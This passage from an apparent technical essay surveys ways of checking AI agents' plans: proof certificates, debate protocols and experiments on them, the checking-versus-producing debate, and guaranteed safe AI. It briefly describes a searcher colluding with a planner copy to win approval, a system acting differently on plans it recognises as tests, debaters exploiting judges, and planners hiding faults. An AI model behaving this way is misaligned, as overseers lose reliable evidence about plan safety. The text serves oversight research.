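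An invariant can be short and still hard to check. When an ordinary logical formula describes the set, confirming that no action leads out of it can be co-NP-complete. Eriksson and colleagues therefore identify restricted ways of describing sets for which the check takes polynomial time. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), Dold, Helmert and colleagues instead have the planner attach a proof of each of the three conditions. The checker verifies these proofs line by line, so its result doesn't depend on the planner's search algorithm being correct. Dold and colleagues calculate that writing the proofs slows a standard search method by only a constant factor, provided that it also slows the method's heuristic by only a constant factor.

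Their certificates prove that no plan has a lower cost, and they use the same kind of sums as the parking example. A similar certificate could support the utilitarian principle. It would contain an invariant and a proof that no state satisfying the invariant has a higher total value than the plan's final state.

Such certificates can still be exponentially long in the size of the task for most relevant kinds of planning, unless NP = PSPACE, according to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025). Their length also depends on the format. In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) replaced the single set with a proof in small steps that can combine several sets. In one extreme case, this reduced the certificate from 19.2 gigabytes to 60 kilobytes.

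Their tests show how often planners can supply certificates in practice. Each planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 697, that each planner proved unsolvable:

| Search method | Without certificates | With certificates | Certificates confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* search with the $h^{\max}$ heuristic | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| A* search with a merge-and-shrink heuristic | 230 | 191 | 184 |
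| Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 |

The A* planners lost up to a fifth of their results when they had to produce certificates, while the clause-learning planner lost none. Many tasks remained unsolved by every method in the table, so a reviewer would have no evidence for them.

The checks also revealed that the clause-learning planner's code used a stronger method than the one its designers had published. As a result, its proofs for two groups of problems were invalid at first, but they passed once the missing information was added.

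Wang and Abdulaziz reduced what people have to trust by proving with a computer that their translation of the planning problem is correct. The program that searches for the certificate can then contain errors without making the verdict wrong. People still have to trust that the description of the actions and events is correct.

### Debating a plan

If the planner can't write a complete proof, the reviewer can have a second system argue against the plan. This is a form of *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may be weaker than both picks the winner.

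"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program to find out what debate could achieve in principle. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in P. If it is given a single piece of evidence to check, it can answer those in NP, and if two perfect debaters argue before it over polynomially many turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE.

Under do-no-harm, one turn is enough. The searcher names a harm and the actions to leave out, and the judge runs two simulations. If a perfect searcher finds nothing, the plan is permissible.

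The Asimovian principle needs more turns. Suppose the searcher claims that a sequence of about a million actions would have avoided the harm. It names the state halfway through the sequence. The planner picks the half it claims is impossible, and the searcher names the state halfway through that half. After 20 turns a single action remains, and the judge checks whether it leads from one named state to the next. A searcher with a real sequence can answer every challenge. If no such sequence exists, at least one half is always impossible, and the planner wins by picking that half each time.

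*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many times a judge has to query the debate. For any problem that debate can decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The planner may not be perfect, because picking the impossible half may require it to solve a problem as hard as planning itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a remedy called *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its protocols let an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. If the planner has already settled the question with a long but manageable calculation, the judge doesn't have to repeat it, but the protocols can't create such a calculation where none exists.

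Another problem is the *obfuscated argument*, in which a debater splits a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of someone who claims that a huge number is prime because it has no factor in any of a thousand ranges. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding the range with the factor may take impractically long. A planner could similarly split "no sub-plan avoids the harm" into 1,024 claims, one for each way to keep or omit the first ten actions.

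In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to pick the false one. If one claim in a thousand is false and nobody can tell which, 99.9% is a reasonable estimate for all of them, and the prover can't gain by challenging any single estimate. The protocol's guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in these estimates don't change the final answer. This assumption suits conclusions supported by many independent reasons, but it fits do-no-harm poorly because one false claim among the 1,024 is enough to make the plan impermissible.

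### When the searcher finds nothing

A real searcher may miss a counterexample, so the strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how often the searcher finds counterexamples that exist. Suppose one plan in ten is impermissible. If the searcher finds a counterexample in 90% of the impermissible plans, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a plan is impermissible from 10% to 1.1%. If it finds one in only 20% of them, the chance falls to 8.2%.

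If the searcher isn't trying to find a counterexample, the chance stays at 10%. This could happen if the planner and the searcher are copies of the same system and both benefit from approval. Even without that incentive, copies may miss the same problems, so a separately built searcher is worth more than a second copy. A reviewer can estimate how often the searcher succeeds by mixing in plans with known counterexamples. These test plans should resemble real ones, because the searcher may work harder on plans it recognises as tests.

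### What experiments with debate have found

If a plan has a formal model, the judge can simulate a proposed counterexample and ignore everything else the debaters say. Most plans by language-model agents have no formal model, so the judge has to weigh the debaters' arguments, and it matters whether debate leads judges to the right answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people and several language models. These judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when a single system argued for one answer. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%,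 though that fall could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is a real improvement for people, but it is far too low for approving dangerous plans, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which systems trained through debate learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Elasky and colleagues studied a task closer to checking plans. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by trying an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge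 tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. These differences plausibly explain when debate helped, but five pairings are too few to establish that.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For plan checking, this suggests putting resources into a better searcher and into testing what it finds.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judges but made them about 3% worse for stronger ones. The figures come from one pair of models. A weakness of the method for safety checks is that two systems that both favor the plan can easily agree to approve it.

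### Is checking easier than producing?

All these methods depend on answers being easier to check than to produce, and researchers disagree about how often they are. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where checking is easier, including sudoku and the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Jan Leike concedes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people struggle to find the bugs in a large program. But if a second model points out a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it.

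People on this side add that a reviewer can ask for more than the finished product. A customer who can't judge a program can demand explanations and good tests, and reject the program if they aren't convincing. A reviewer can likewise refuse any plan that is too hard to check and ask for another.

Critics answer that the favourite examples were chosen from problems whose solutions are easy to check. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. A buyer of code can see that it runs but may be unable to tell whether it has a security hole. Defining "secure" exactly can be as much work as writing the code. Asking for another attempt doesn't help a buyer who can't see the fault, and a hostile supplier will look for faults that the buyer is likely to miss.

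The two sides are mostly describing different questions, and each has a counterpart in plan checking:

| Example | What the checker has to decide | Similar question about a plan |
|---|---|---|
| A completed sudoku | whether one grid fits the rules | whether the plan reaches its goal, or breaks a rule about one run |
| A reported bug | whether one input breaks the program | whether one sub-plan avoids the harm |
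| Code without security holes | whether every input is safe | whether every sub-plan ends with the harm |
| A program that stops | whether an unlimited process ever ends | whether a system with an uncapped counter always obeys a rule |

Do-no-harm gives the critics a clear example of a constraint that makes checking a plan harder than producing one. Doing nothing is always permissible, so producing a permissible plan takes no work, but checking someone else's plan is co-NP-complete. A planner that builds its plan around a secret combination of omissions also knows the fault from the start, while the checker might never find it.

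The strongest reply is to require the planner to prove that its plan is permissible. The planner with the secret combination can't supply a valid certificate, because none exists for an impermissible plan. An honest planner can choose plans that are easy to certify, such as those that end without any harm, which one simulation can confirm. The checker then never has to solve the hard cases, but it will refuse some good plans that have no short proof. The number of useful plans lost would have to be measured, and it probably differs between a warehouse and a hospital. The policy also assumes that refusing is safe, which is false under the Asimovian principle.

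### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same policy to whole AI systems. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

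In 2024 they presented this as a set of research directions that could plausibly lead to such guarantees. The verifier now looks like the most advanced part. Formally verified programs have checked very large proofs, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes AI agents that build verified checkers for solvers that don't need to be trusted. But these successes involve problems with exact definitions, which an office file server or a hospital ward lacks.

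The main objection is that a proof applies only to the world model. If the model of the file server omits the midnight job, the office agent can supply a valid proof for its backup plan, and even a better verifier would accept it.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to predict everything, as long as it allows for what its builders don't know. It could assume that any folder without a written retention rule may be emptied at any time. The agent's plan would then fail the check, and the agent would have to find a protected location for the backups first. Critics can also inspect an explicit model for omissions, which they can't do with a system's unexplained judgement that a plan is safe. As with shields, the drawback is that an overcautious model rules out useful work.

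The reply only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to judge whether the model is cautious enough. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. Without more information about what happens in that case, the best limit on the total risk is about 1%. Proving a tighter limit within the model would barely change that, so further effort should go into testing the model.
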